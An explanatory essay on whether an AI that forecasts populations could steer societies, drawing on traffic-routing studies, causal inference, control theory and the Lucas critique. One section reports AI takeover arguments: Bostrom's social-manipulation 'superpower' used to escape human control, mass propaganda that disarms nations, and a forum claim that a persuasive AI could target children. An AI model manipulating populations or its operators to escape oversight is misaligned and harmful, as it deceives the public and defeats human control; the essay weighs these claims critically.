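# Could an AI that forecasts populations steer societies, or would people's reactions defeat it?

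## What it means to forecast a society and to steer it

Governments, banks and companies forecast what large groups of people will do, such as how many will drive into a city on a Monday morning, how they will vote and how much they will spend. AI systems already do part of this work, and one might some day do it better than any human institution. That may not be enough to steer a society, which means choosing actions that move a population's behaviour towards a state the system or its owner has picked. The main doubt is that people respond to forecasts of their own behaviour, and to actions based on those forecasts, and their responses can change the outcome. Economists were already raising this doubt about forecasts of the economy in the 1920s.

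Road traffic shows the difficulty on a small scale. Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic from live information about its users and historical data from governments, as Wang (2026) describes in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*. Suppose the app forecasts that the ring road will be clear at eight o'clock. Drivers who see the forecast switch to the ring road, and by ten past eight it is full. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning research on predictions that change what they predict, gives traffic as its example of a self-defeating forecast. The app had the underlying pattern right, since the road would have been clear if nobody had seen the forecast, but it didn't account for how drivers would react. A better app might predict those reactions. It might even use them to steer traffic, sending drivers on different routes until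 the traffic settled where the operator wanted it. It is an open question how far this kind of steering would work in markets or elections.

### Three abilities

People who talk about "predicting society" tend to conflate three abilities. The first is making a baseline forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if nobody does anything new. The second is forecasting what would happen if someone intervened, for example by closing a lane or changing the app's advice. The third is having the means to intervene.

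Statisticians distinguish baseline forecasts from forecasts of interventions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains the distinction with the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung holds associations, meaning what tends to go with what. The next rung holds probabilities of the form P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the probability of outcome y when someone forces X to take the value x. If a traffic app shows a road in red, the road is very probably slow, because the app colours slow roads red. But if someone forces the app to show a clear road in red, the road will probably stay clear, because drivers will avoid it. Estimating this second probability requires a controlled experiment or a causal model, because records of past traffic, however long, are not enough by themselves. Hofman and colleagues use the same distinction in their scheme for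 sorting empirical social science, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* summarises. They classify each piece of work by whether it aims at prediction or explanation, and by whether it involves intervention or only observation.

On the roads, each ability can exist without the others. Someone who has commuted for twenty years can make an excellent baseline forecast of where the queue will be at half past eight. But she does not know how the queue would change if the council closed a junction, and she has no power to close one.

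Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) are in nearly the opposite position. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, they forecast what would happen if more drivers followed navigation services, but they cannot make anyone use one. They simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of real trips and the routes that services such as Google Maps and TomTom recommend. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, while the remaining drivers chose their own routes. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more drivers followed the advice. Past a threshold that varied by city and service, the benefit levelled off or shrank, and in Rome heavy use of Bing Maps pushed emissions 9.1% above the level with no app. Their simulation does not predict traffic on a particular day,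 because they requested routes under typical conditions to exclude accidents, strikes and roadworks, which it could not model.

Leonia, New Jersey, could restrict traffic on its streets but did not foresee the effects of doing so. According to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*, the town responded to app-routed traffic by closing many streets to through traffic during commuting hours, with heavy fines for drivers from elsewhere. Neighbouring towns did the same. Local shops then lost customers who could no longer get through, which nobody had intended.

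Google has some of all three abilities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that Google Research ran in ten large US cities over six months. The researchers picked roughly 100 regularly congested stretches of road in each city and penalized them in the routing algorithm, so that it favored other routes with similar travel times. They switched this change on and off on alternating days. The change altered the route advice for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% at the median on the chosen stretches, and by about 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that took the diverted cars. The effects are small, and Google is reporting on its own product, but comparing whole cities on alternating days is a reasonable way to separate cause from coincidence.

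The experiment also qualifies an assumption of Cornacchia and colleagues, who supposed that navigation services serve each driver separately because they can neither enforce nor forecast whether drivers will comply. Those limits may well put the best possible traffic pattern out of reach, but a modest push in a chosen direction required much less control and foresight. Google could find out what rerouting would do without a complete theory of drivers, by rerouting them and measuring the result. An actor that can intervene can learn by experiment what its interventions will do, while a pure forecaster has to rely on a causal model or on experiments that other people happen to have run.

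### Why a crowd can be more regular than its members

The number of cars that cross a bridge between eight and nine may differ little from one Tuesday to the next, even though nobody can say whether a particular driver will leave home at 7.50 or 8.05. Some drivers are late and others early, so the differences mostly cancel out, and the more drivers there are, the smaller the remainder is in proportion to the total. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, compares studying populations this way to thermodynamics, which describes the average behaviour of a vast number of molecules without following any one of them.

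The cancelling depends on people having separate reasons for what they do. A snowstorm delays everyone at once, so adding more drivers does not average it away. A forecast that everyone reads is also a shared cause. In simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, the number of road segments in use in Florence fell by 12 to 14% when every driver followed an app. So a popular forecast can reduce the independence that made the crowd easy to forecast, although whoever runs the app at least knows which way the crowd is likely to go.

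Enfascination's *How Asimov was right and wrong about social prediction* argues that how predictable a population is depends more on the kind of behaviour than on the number of people. It draws on the mathematician David Sumpter, who separates "statistical" phenomena such as voting, where individual choices add up, from "interactive" ones such as flocking, where each member responds to the others.

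### Forecasts that people respond to

Social systems are reflexive, meaning that people respond to forecasts of their behaviour, and to actions based on those forecasts, in ways that change the outcome. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely. For example, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, so it displays the clip prominently, which raises the chance of a click. A self-negating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when an app forecasts that a ring road will be clear and drivers fill it in response.

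The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a related distinction in 1954 between private and public forecasts. A private forecast is hidden from the people it concerns, and nobody acts on it. A traffic engineer's estimate that never leaves her desk is private. A public forecast can change what people do, as the same estimate might if it were sent to a million phones. A forecast used to steer people is therefore not private in this sense, even if it is kept secret. If the engineer tells nobody her estimate but retimes the traffic lights because of it, drivers will respond to the lights, and the estimate will have changed the traffic.

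How much harm this does depends on the kind of relation behind the forecast. A reduced-form relation is a statistical pattern between measured quantities, with no model of the decisions that produce it. For example, a certain side street may be empty at eight every morning, but that pattern would end if a popular app recommended the street. A structural relation stays the same when a given policy or intervention changes. The link between the number of cars on a road and the speed at which they can move is structural with respect to rerouting, since it holds whether habit or an app brought the cars there. Adding a lane would change this link, so a relation is structural only with respect to particular changes. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, makes the general point that reduced-form relations shift when policy changes, because people's expectations depend on the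 policy.

An actor who doubts its own forecasts can still check results as it goes. Open-loop steering follows a plan settled in advance, as when a town closes its streets at fixed hours whatever happens. Closed-loop steering measures the result and corrects, as when an operator reads the speeds on a road every few minutes and adjusts its advice. This feedback makes up for much of what the actor can't predict, but it can also cause problems. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show with a mathematical model that drivers who follow live routing can swing back and forth between highways, as each group moves to the faster road and slows it down. Old information makes this worse. In the two-road model of *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), the swings grow once the delay in travel-time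 information passes a critical length, until the whole system jams. Both papers offer remedies that make people react less. Bianchin and Pasqualetti regulate the rate at which drivers respond, and in the two-road model it is enough that only some drivers have the information.

### Psychohistory

The best-known picture of a society guided by forecasts comes from Isaac Asimov's novels in *The Foundation Trilogy*. They imagine "psychohistory", a branch of mathematics that predicts how large masses of people will react to social and economic forces. Its inventor, Hari Seldon, calculates a 92.5% chance that the capital of a galactic empire will be destroyed within three centuries. The method works only if the population is large enough for statistical treatment and does not know of the analysis, so that its reactions stay random.

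Seldon's powers are more limited than the idea's reputation suggests. His baseline forecast is that the empire will fall and thirty thousand years of anarchy will follow. He can also forecast the effects of interventions, and warns the head of the government that executing him would bring the capital down within fifty years, because the news would convince people that the future held nothing for them. But he cannot stop the fall. He testifies that a trend with so many people behind it has enormous inertia, and that his hundred thousand followers can deflect events "just a little". In the story, that is enough to cut the anarchy to a thousand years.

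The requirement of ignorance is a response to reflexivity, since people who knew the forecasts could act differently and make them wrong. SF Encyclopedia's *Psychohistory* notes that the trilogy's plot depends on this condition, and that Asimov himself strongly doubted whether psychohistory could work. Ignorance would not protect the forecasts completely, because Seldon's followers act on the population, and people can respond to those actions without having heard of the mathematics, just as drivers respond to retimed lights. The requirement of size has a weakness too, because a single person can still disrupt the plan, as a mutant called the Mule does in the trilogy by controlling other people's emotions.

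### What "defeat" could mean

The claim that people's reactions would defeat a forecaster could mean at least three things. People may respond to the forecast in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. An intervention may fail to produce the behaviour the actor wanted. Or an intervention may work at first, but its effect may fade as people notice and adjust. Google's rerouting experiment is informative about whether an intervention works, but much less so about whether its effect fades. Because the change switched on and off from day to day, drivers had little opportunity to learn that the old bottlenecks were running faster and to drift back to them.

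These failures can occur separately. If an operator who wants a bridge empty forecasts a jam there and drivers stay away, the forecast is false but the steering has worked. Conversely, an app might forecast exactly how full the ring road will be after everyone has read the forecast, without moving any drivers where its operator wants them. Evidence that forecasts fail once published is therefore only weak evidence that steering is impossible. An effect that fades may also be enough for someone who needs it only briefly, such as on election day.

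Views on whether such an AI could steer societies fall into roughly four positions. The first is that forecasting gives control. The forum post *Is social theory our doom?* argues that a science able to predict society would also let someone manipulate it. The second is that people's reactions destroy the patterns that forecasts rely on. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this argument in 1928 against the possibility of economic forecasting. The third is that nobody can predict societies far enough ahead to steer them. Turchin argues that the mathematics of chaos, which was developed after Asimov's stories, rules out precise forecasts over decades. The fourth is that a forecast can allow for its own effects, since Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a public forecast can still come true under certain conditions.

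The four positions do not all contradict one another. Chaos is an objection to long-range forecasts, but not to a forecast of next week's traffic. Morgenstern's argument is about the effects of publishing a forecast with authority. The reply from the 1950s shows that such a forecast can be accurate, but not that it can move a population to a chosen state. The belief that forecasting gives control needs the most evidence, because control requires reliable forecasts of what interventions would do and the means to carry them out, and a good baseline forecast provides neither.

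## The case that a good enough forecaster could steer a society

People who think a superhuman AI could steer a society usually have in mind a system that also uses its forecasts to choose what to do. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome. Its example of a predictor is the stock market, where today's price for Microsoft is a decent guide to tomorrow's because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. Its example of a steerer is Stockfish, a chess program that checkmates human opponents game after game, whatever they try.

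Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictors converge because they are all checked against the same reality, while two equally skilled steerers may aim for opposite outcomes. A better election forecast is therefore useful to every party that has it. They also argue that predicting well takes some steering, because it requires experiments, which have to be planned. This applies to societies too, as Google learned the effects of rerouting drivers by doing it. But their supplement makes no claim about whole populations, and chess, unlike a society, has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a single opponent.

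Readers made a related argument in the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson arguing that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. One replied that intelligence is about "doing things to funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions". An expert pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep it where her flippers still control it. Another added that an AI asked for a plan would pick one that does not depend on predicting unpredictable things. This is a strong point because it reduces how much someone must know to steer a society. If a government wants the streets empty by ten and can stop the trains at nine, it does not need to forecast where each person would have gone.

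Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to a claim about populations. One of the six "superpowers" he thinks an AI could use to take over the world is social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists the uses of this power as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the actions the AI wants. An AI could do much of that by manipulating a few people, such as its operators. But elsewhere Bostrom discusses whole societies. He observes that revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate before drastic and irreversible acts, and suggests that a superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly. He also imagines a power far ahead in technology whose propaganda is so effective that it wins over most people in other nations, which then disarm voluntarily. He offers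 this as an extreme case, in an argument about how little a takeover might require, and does not explain how the propaganda would work.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI with this one could by definition outdo any counter-campaign. It is less clear that greater intelligence would bring such an ability. The reading-group summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. Bostrom argues that an AI skilled at improving itself could acquire whatever political skills it lacked. This addresses the view that AI would be clever but socially inept, but it leaves open how much power over a population the best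 possible political skills would give.

Influencing a population is a different task from influencing a person. *Strategies of Persuasion* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) separates the problem of swaying a single decision maker from the problem of choosing whom to sway. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* deals mostly with swaying individuals. It argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than human cult leaders would be enough, and that it could target children if adults proved too hard to convert. *Is social theory our doom?* considers the mass of people, and warns that democracy would stop making sense even as a concept, because public opinion would merely reflect the algorithms that controlled it. Leaders would be open to the same control, though perhaps with more uncertainty, since the law of large numbers makes a crowd easier to predict than one person.

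### Ten million voters

Suppose that 10 million people vote yes or no, each independently and with an even chance of either. The standard deviation of the yes share, a measure of how far it typically differs from 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000,000), or about 0.016 percentage points, which is roughly 1,600 votes. Nobody could predict how a particular person would vote, but a forecast of a 50% yes share would almost never be off by more than 0.05 percentage points.

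Real voters are not independent, because they face the same prices and hear about the same scandals. Suppose the correlation between any two of them is 0.01. This is so slight that two strangers would vote the same way 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. The variance of the yes share is now

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where p is the chance of a yes vote, N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation. For an electorate this large, the result is very close to p(1 − p)ρ, or 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That is more than 300 times the earlier figure. N has almost dropped out of the formula, so a larger electorate would be no easier to forecast. Ten million slightly correlated voters are about as unpredictable as a hundred independent ones.

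Nearly all of the forecaster's uncertainty therefore comes from shared shocks, the events and moods that affect everyone together. Detailed data on every voter would help little unless it helped to forecast those shocks. Even if the forecaster could account for 90% of the variance they cause, its error would still have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

Those who believe in steering can reply that shared shocks also let one action influence many people. Gaining a percentage point one voter at a time means changing 100,000 votes. Moving the shared component by a fifth of its standard deviation has the same effect, and a cut in fuel tax or a well-timed news story might do it. The arithmetic is right, but the correlation shows only that voters have causes in common, and some of those causes, such as a mild winter, are beyond anyone's control.

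Better forecasts also make a small push more valuable. Suppose an actor expects a race to be tied and can add one point to its side's share of the vote. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the push raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. If better forecasting cuts the standard deviation to half a point, the same push raises the chance to about 98%. The actor now knows that one point can decide this race, though its influence over voters hasn't grown, and it can save its effort in races where one point won't matter. An actor with hundreds of contests to choose from would probably find some that close. Forecasting can therefore turn a weak means of influence into a reliable one, provided that the other side does not push back.

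### Steering as a search

A forecaster can steer a society by searching through actions. It needs a model of the population, a list of possible actions and a way to score outcomes. It simulates the population's response to each action, scores the results and carries out the action that scored best. In Pearl's notation, it chooses the action a with the highest expected score under P(Y | do(a)), the probability of each outcome Y if someone takes that action.

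A water company that wants households to use less water during a drought could send letters comparing their use with their neighbours', raise the price, or ban hosepipes. Its records may show that households that received letters used more water than the rest, because in the past it wrote to the heaviest users. A model that has learned only this association will rank letters last, though it could be excellent at predicting next month's consumption, because a letter is a good sign of a heavy user. The search needs an estimate of how a letter would change water use in a household that would not otherwise have received one.

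Stockfish also searches, but the rules of chess determine exactly which position follows each move. A model of a society has to estimate its rules from data, and searching makes the errors in those estimates more harmful. If 1,000 campaign messages all have no effect, and a model's estimate of each one's effect is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring message will typically have a predicted gain of more than three points. The more actions the steerer considers, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one ranks first because of an error. A careful steerer can discount high scores, or test the leading candidates on small groups before using them widely, which is a form of closed-loop steering.

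### What feedback can add

There is a mathematical limit on how much such feedback can help. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved it for a general model of a controller acting on an uncertain system, and gave a new proof four years later in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. Their bound is

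ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X; C).

The left-hand side is the reduction in the system's entropy a controller achieves with feedback. ΔH_open^max is the largest reduction a controller with the same actions could achieve without measuring the system, from any starting distribution. The mutual information, I(X; C), is the number of bits the controller has gathered about the system's current state.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a single bit that a controller can either leave alone or flip. For example, suppose a village is equally likely to support or oppose a plan, and an actor can either leave its opinion alone or reverse it. If the actor does not know the opinion, the odds stay even whatever it does. If it learns the opinion first, it can reverse opposition and leave support alone, so the village always ends up in favour. The actor has then used one bit of information to remove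 one bit of uncertainty. If it relies on a poll that is wrong one time in ten, it gets about 0.53 bits of information, and the village ends up in favour nine times out of ten.

An actor that could compel support, whatever the village thought, would need no information at all. Coercion can thus replace foresight, as it does for the government that stops the trains. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a forum guide to the theorem, makes the same point with an example about noise. Noise-cancelling headphones have to measure the noise to cancel it, while earplugs reduce it without measuring anything. The guide also notes that information can be useless, for example when no available action affects the outcome.

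The bound applies to societies only loosely, because it concerns how concentrated the outcomes are, and an actor also cares which outcomes they are. If the village poll were always wrong, the actor would reverse support and leave opposition alone, so the village would end up hostile every time. The final entropy would still be zero, and this controller would be optimal by Touchette and Lloyd's measure.

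A small amount of information can have a large effect without violating the bound. Suppose ten villages, each equally likely to be for or against the plan, all trust the same one of two leaders, and the actor can win over only one leader. If it picks the trusted leader, all ten villages will support the plan. Otherwise nothing changes. The initial uncertainty is eleven bits, ten about the villages' opinions and one about which leader they trust. An actor that picks a leader blindly removes five bits, while one that first learns whom the villages trust removes ten, so one bit of information adds five bits of control. This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_open^max is a maximum over all starting distributions, including one in which everybody already knows which leader the villages trust. The example is encouraging for the steering case because it suggests that a few well-chosen facts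 about a society could give an actor far more control than their number implies.

The most serious gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed table of probabilities for how the system responds to each action. In a society, that table is the hardest thing to learn, and I(X; C) does not count what the actor knows about it. A fixed table also can't represent villagers who work out what the actor is doing and respond differently next time. Researchers have extended parts of the theory to repeated actions, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes, and to a wider class of goals, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). Touchette and Lloyd left to future work both systems with many interacting parts and controllers that learn.

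### What the case assumes

To steer a society, a forecaster needs the means to act. Bostrom explains how his AI could get them, since his list of superpowers includes hacking and economic productivity, which would let it obtain money and infrastructure. But people can sometimes take such means away, because wealth and access depend on rules that other people can change. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathered a large share of the world's wealth, and another replied that the world would shut its stock markets before it tolerated such dominance. The second reader may have been too confident.

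The case also assumes that the steerer has no equal opponent. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argued that rivals who get feedback and respond faster could cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan. A campaign that polls daily can see that its opponent's message is working and answer it within the week, without having predicted it. Bostrom's definition of a superpower excludes such rivals, but a world with several AIs of similar ability would contain them. Opposition would matter less if the steerer acted just before a deadline, when its rivals had no time to respond.

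Finally, the steerer's model must stay accurate after the steerer acts. The steerer uses a model of people's past behaviour to choose the best action, then takes that action to change their behaviour. The model may stay accurate enough after a single unobtrusive action that is similar to ones people have met before. If the steering lasts for years, people have time to learn what the steerer does and plan around it.

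## The case that people's reactions destroy the patterns a forecaster relies on

Economists spent half a century developing the objection that when someone uses a model to steer people, their reactions make the model wrong. They began with forecasts that fail simply because someone publishes them. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. One of his targets was the Harvard Economic Service, which based its forecasts on three curves that had tended to change direction one after another. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such regularities. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, his more original objection was that an authoritative, widely read forecast causes economic activity that changes the outcome.

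Suppose a trusted service forecasts that the price of wheat will rise from 100 to 120 by March. Merchants who believe it ship in extra wheat, and by March the price is only 105. If the service had anticipated the extra shipments and forecast 105, fewer merchants would have sent wheat and the price would have ended above 105. Morgenstern compared the problem to Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes by train. Holmes can get off at Dover or at an earlier stop, and each man's best choice depends on what he thinks the other expects him to do.

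Morgenstern concluded too much from this. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it, and economists showed in the 1950s that a forecaster can sometimes find a number that stays correct after people react to its publication. His argument is also about whether forecasts can be accurate, and even a false forecast can steer people. If a voter always does the opposite of what she is told she will do, no forecast of her vote that she hears can be right, but anyone can get her to vote yes by telling her she will vote no.

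The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that new knowledge strongly influences history, and that no society can predict what it will later know, because no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. A person in 1900 who could have said how penicillin would work, for example, would already have made part of the discovery. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper accepted that the short version of his argument was not a logical proof. He published a fuller version in 1982, which he meant to cover calculating machines as well as human scientists.

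The argument rules out only predicting one's own discoveries. A machine far ahead of a society in science might predict the society's next discoveries, much as a chemistry teacher can predict what her pupils will find in the laboratory. But it could not predict its own later discoveries, which would also affect the society if the machine used them. New knowledge also tends to matter more over decades than over the weeks before an election.

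Popper accepted some short-range forecasting and intervention. He distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies, which he thought possible over the long term only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", a form of closed-loop steering in which planners pursue one goal at a time, watch for side effects and correct them. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a thousand-year plan like Hari Seldon's, but hardly an objection to an actor that takes small steps and measures the results.

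### Which relations survive a change of policy

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch asked which economic relations someone could rely on while changing the economy. He used the word "autonomy" in a memorandum for a 1938 conference on Jan Tinbergen's statistical work for the League of Nations. A speaker at a later conference, recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, explained that Frisch meant a feature of the economy that stays the same when other things change.

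Trygve Haavelmo credited Frisch with the term and many of the ideas, and developed them in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his 1944 monograph on probability in economics. In his example, an engineer who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. A driver could use this relation to hold a chosen speed, but it doesn't show how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as a working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy because they still hold when parts of the car change. Haavelmo compared the accelerator relation to the Harvard curves.

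Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. In his definition, a relation is more autonomous the more of an economy's plausible structures it holds in. He called a relation "confluent" if it results from combining two or more others. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations behind it, and usually less, because a change in any of them can break it.

Haavelmo also explained why people who work from data often end up with fragile relations. A factor can have a large potential influence on an outcome but almost no influence in the records, because it barely varied during the period they cover. Researchers drop the factor because a simpler formula fits just as well. When the factor later changes, the formula fails and they can't say why. A machine-learning system trained on the same records could make the same mistake, and more records of the same kind would not help.

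Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a forecaster who expects the structure to stay the same can use a statistical fit without understanding it, but someone who means to change the structure needs to know how its parts work. For example, a shopkeeper who has always closed on Sundays can forecast Monday's sales from old receipts, but can't tell from the receipts alone how many Monday customers would come on Sunday instead if the shop opened that day.

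### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), drew on these ideas to criticize the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. He acknowledged that earlier economists, Marschak among them, had anticipated most of his criticisms. He argued that the equations in such a model describe people's decisions. People's best decisions depend on what they expect, and therefore on the policy they think they face, so a change of policy will change the equations.

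An invented economy makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose that, with everything in percent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

When inflation is what people expected, unemployment is 6%. When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods, and hire more workers. Suppose also that the central bank has kept inflation close to 2% for years, with random ups and downs, so that people always expect 2%. Putting 2 in place of expected inflation gives

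unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

An analyst who doesn't consider expectations will find this second equation in the data. Years with 1% inflation have 6.5% unemployment, and years with 3% inflation have 5.5%. The fit can be perfect. The analyst calculates that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 7 − 3 = 4%, and advises the bank to aim for that.

In the first year, the advice works. People still expect 2% inflation, so unemployment is 6 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4%, as forecast. But if inflation stays at 6%, people come to expect it and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to 6 − 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 6%, with inflation three times as high as before. An analyst who collected new data with inflation near 6% would find the line 9 − 0.5 × inflation. The original equation, which includes expected inflation, has held throughout. The analyst's earlier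 equation was confluent in Haavelmo's sense, because it combined the original equation with people's expectation of 2% inflation, and that expectation changed.

The bank could keep unemployment at 4% only by raising inflation above what people expected every year. If people expect whatever inflation was last year, the bank would need 10% inflation in the second year and 14% in the third. If it instead brought inflation back to 2% while people expected 6%, unemployment would rise to 8%.

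How much the bank gains therefore depends on how quickly people revise their expectations. If they close half the gap each year, unemployment runs at 4%, 5%, 5.5% and 5.75% over the first four years. If the bank announces its plan and everyone believes it, there is no gain. If the bank doesn't announce its plan, a government facing an election at the end of the first year gets the full two-point drop in unemployment before the vote.

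Lucas's own inflation example has the same form but is about output. It concerns the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. He also worked through two cases in which people's expectations have different effects.

Consumer spending is one example. In the theory Lucas used, people spend a steady share of what they believe their long-run income to be, and they judge that partly from recent pay. Suppose analysts have seen spending rise by 30 cents for each extra dollar of income, because people usually doubt that the extra dollar will last. If the government credibly promises everyone an extra dollar a year permanently, people may immediately spend 90 cents of it, three times the forecast. When everybody knows that a tax surcharge is temporary, they expect their normal income to return, so they cut their spending by less than the old pattern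 implies.

The other case is a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of American tax policies by implicitly assuming that firms regarded each change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession works because it is temporary, so firms hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated how investment would respond if a credit switched on and off at random in a pattern that firms understood. If the credit stayed off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on would raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. If it came often but never lasted, the increase would be about seven times what the standard method implied. He thought the 4.5 figure would probably be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

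The tax credit counts against the view that people's reactions always defeat the steerer. Firms that foresaw the end of the credit made the policy stronger. The old estimates were badly wrong, but a government that understood what firms expected would have found the credit more powerful than it had thought.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well, and he expected them to improve. But he pointed out that forecasters achieved this by often revising their equations, rarely checking them against data from before 1947, and shifting them up or down when recent errors all ran in one direction. Such adjustments can help a model follow a changing pattern for the next few quarters, but they don't show what an untried policy would do. For the same reason, an AI's record of accurate forecasts would be poor evidence that it could steer a society.

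Lucas's remarks on secrecy apply to covert steering. If a government openly changes its rules and people understand the change, economists have some hope of forecasting the response. If it makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the pattern only gradually, and Lucas thought no conceivable model could forecast what they would do. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must explain their policies to them. Whoever steers a society secretly can still benefit from surprise, but must guess when it will wear off and what people will believe afterwards. Lucas probably went too far in ruling out every future model, since researchers can run experiments on how people learn from unexplained events.

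### Policies that people see coming

In 1975 Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace reached a more drastic conclusion, which economists call the policy-ineffectiveness proposition: only unexpected monetary policy can move output and employment. The invented economy is enough to show why. Suppose everyone knows that the central bank raises inflation after a year of high unemployment, following the rule

inflation = 2 + b × (last year's unemployment − 6) + error,

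where b is the strength of the bank's response and the error is random. People already know last year's unemployment, so they can work out everything on the right-hand side except the error. Inflation differs from what they expected only by that error, which means that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × error.

The number b has dropped out. However hard the bank tries to fight unemployment, its rule has no effect, and only its mistakes do.

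The proof assumes that people know the rule and use it correctly, that they have the same information as the bank, and that wages and prices adjust as soon as expectations do. In 1977 Stanley Fischer, and Edmund Phelps and John Taylor in a separate paper, dropped the last assumption. A worker with a two-year contract may foresee how the bank will respond to a recession in the second year but be unable to renegotiate, so a policy can work even if everyone foresees it. Sargent later accepted that policy could matter even when people's expectations were rational. Outside economics, people also often can't act on what they foresee. A family that expects its town to decline may be unable to move because it has a mortgage and children in the local school.

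The assumption of equal information is the least likely to hold for a superhuman forecaster. Suppose something is about to add one point to unemployment, and only the bank can see it coming. The bank can cancel the effect by raising inflation two points above what people expect. It can do this for decades, even if everyone knows that it does, because people cannot tell beforehand which years will bring the extra inflation. But it cannot hold average unemployment below 6% this way, because people will learn the average inflation rate, so the surprises have to average zero. In this model, superior information lets a steerer influence unemployment in particular years but not its long-run average. That would still be valuable to an actor who cared about one particular year.

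### Gaming a measure

People often mention Goodhart's law and Campbell's law alongside the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. He was writing about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the same decade that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the activity it is meant to measure.

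Campbell's law describes gaming. Suppose a city promotes police commanders whose districts record fewer burglaries. Some officers start to record break-ins as lost property, and the figures improve while burglars carry on as before. In the invented economy, the unemployment figures were accurate, but people had changed their minds about future prices. Goodhart's law covers both cases because it doesn't specify why the regularity collapses.

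Gaming and revised expectations call for different remedies. Preventing gaming requires a measure that is harder to fake, such as a survey that asks residents whether anyone has broken into their homes. A better survey would not have helped the central bank, which needed to know what people would come to expect. Secrecy could prevent much of the gaming, because officers can game a target only if they know or guess what their superiors reward. But people could still revise their expectations under a covert steerer, since shoppers notice rising prices whether or not they know that a central bank exists.

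### How far the argument reaches

The Lucas critique gives reasons why a pattern may shift when policy changes, but no estimate of how far. In the invented economy, let f be the fraction of the rise in inflation that people come to expect. With inflation at 6%, unemployment is 4 + 2f percent. If f is 1, unemployment is 6% and the whole gain disappears. If f is 0.1, unemployment is 4.2% and the analyst's advice was nearly right. The value of f presumably depends on whether people notice the change and whether responding is worth the effort, and few households would change their budgets because inflation had gone from 2% to 2.3%. Evidence is needed to settle how large such shifts usually are, and economists still disagree about how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s the critique explains.

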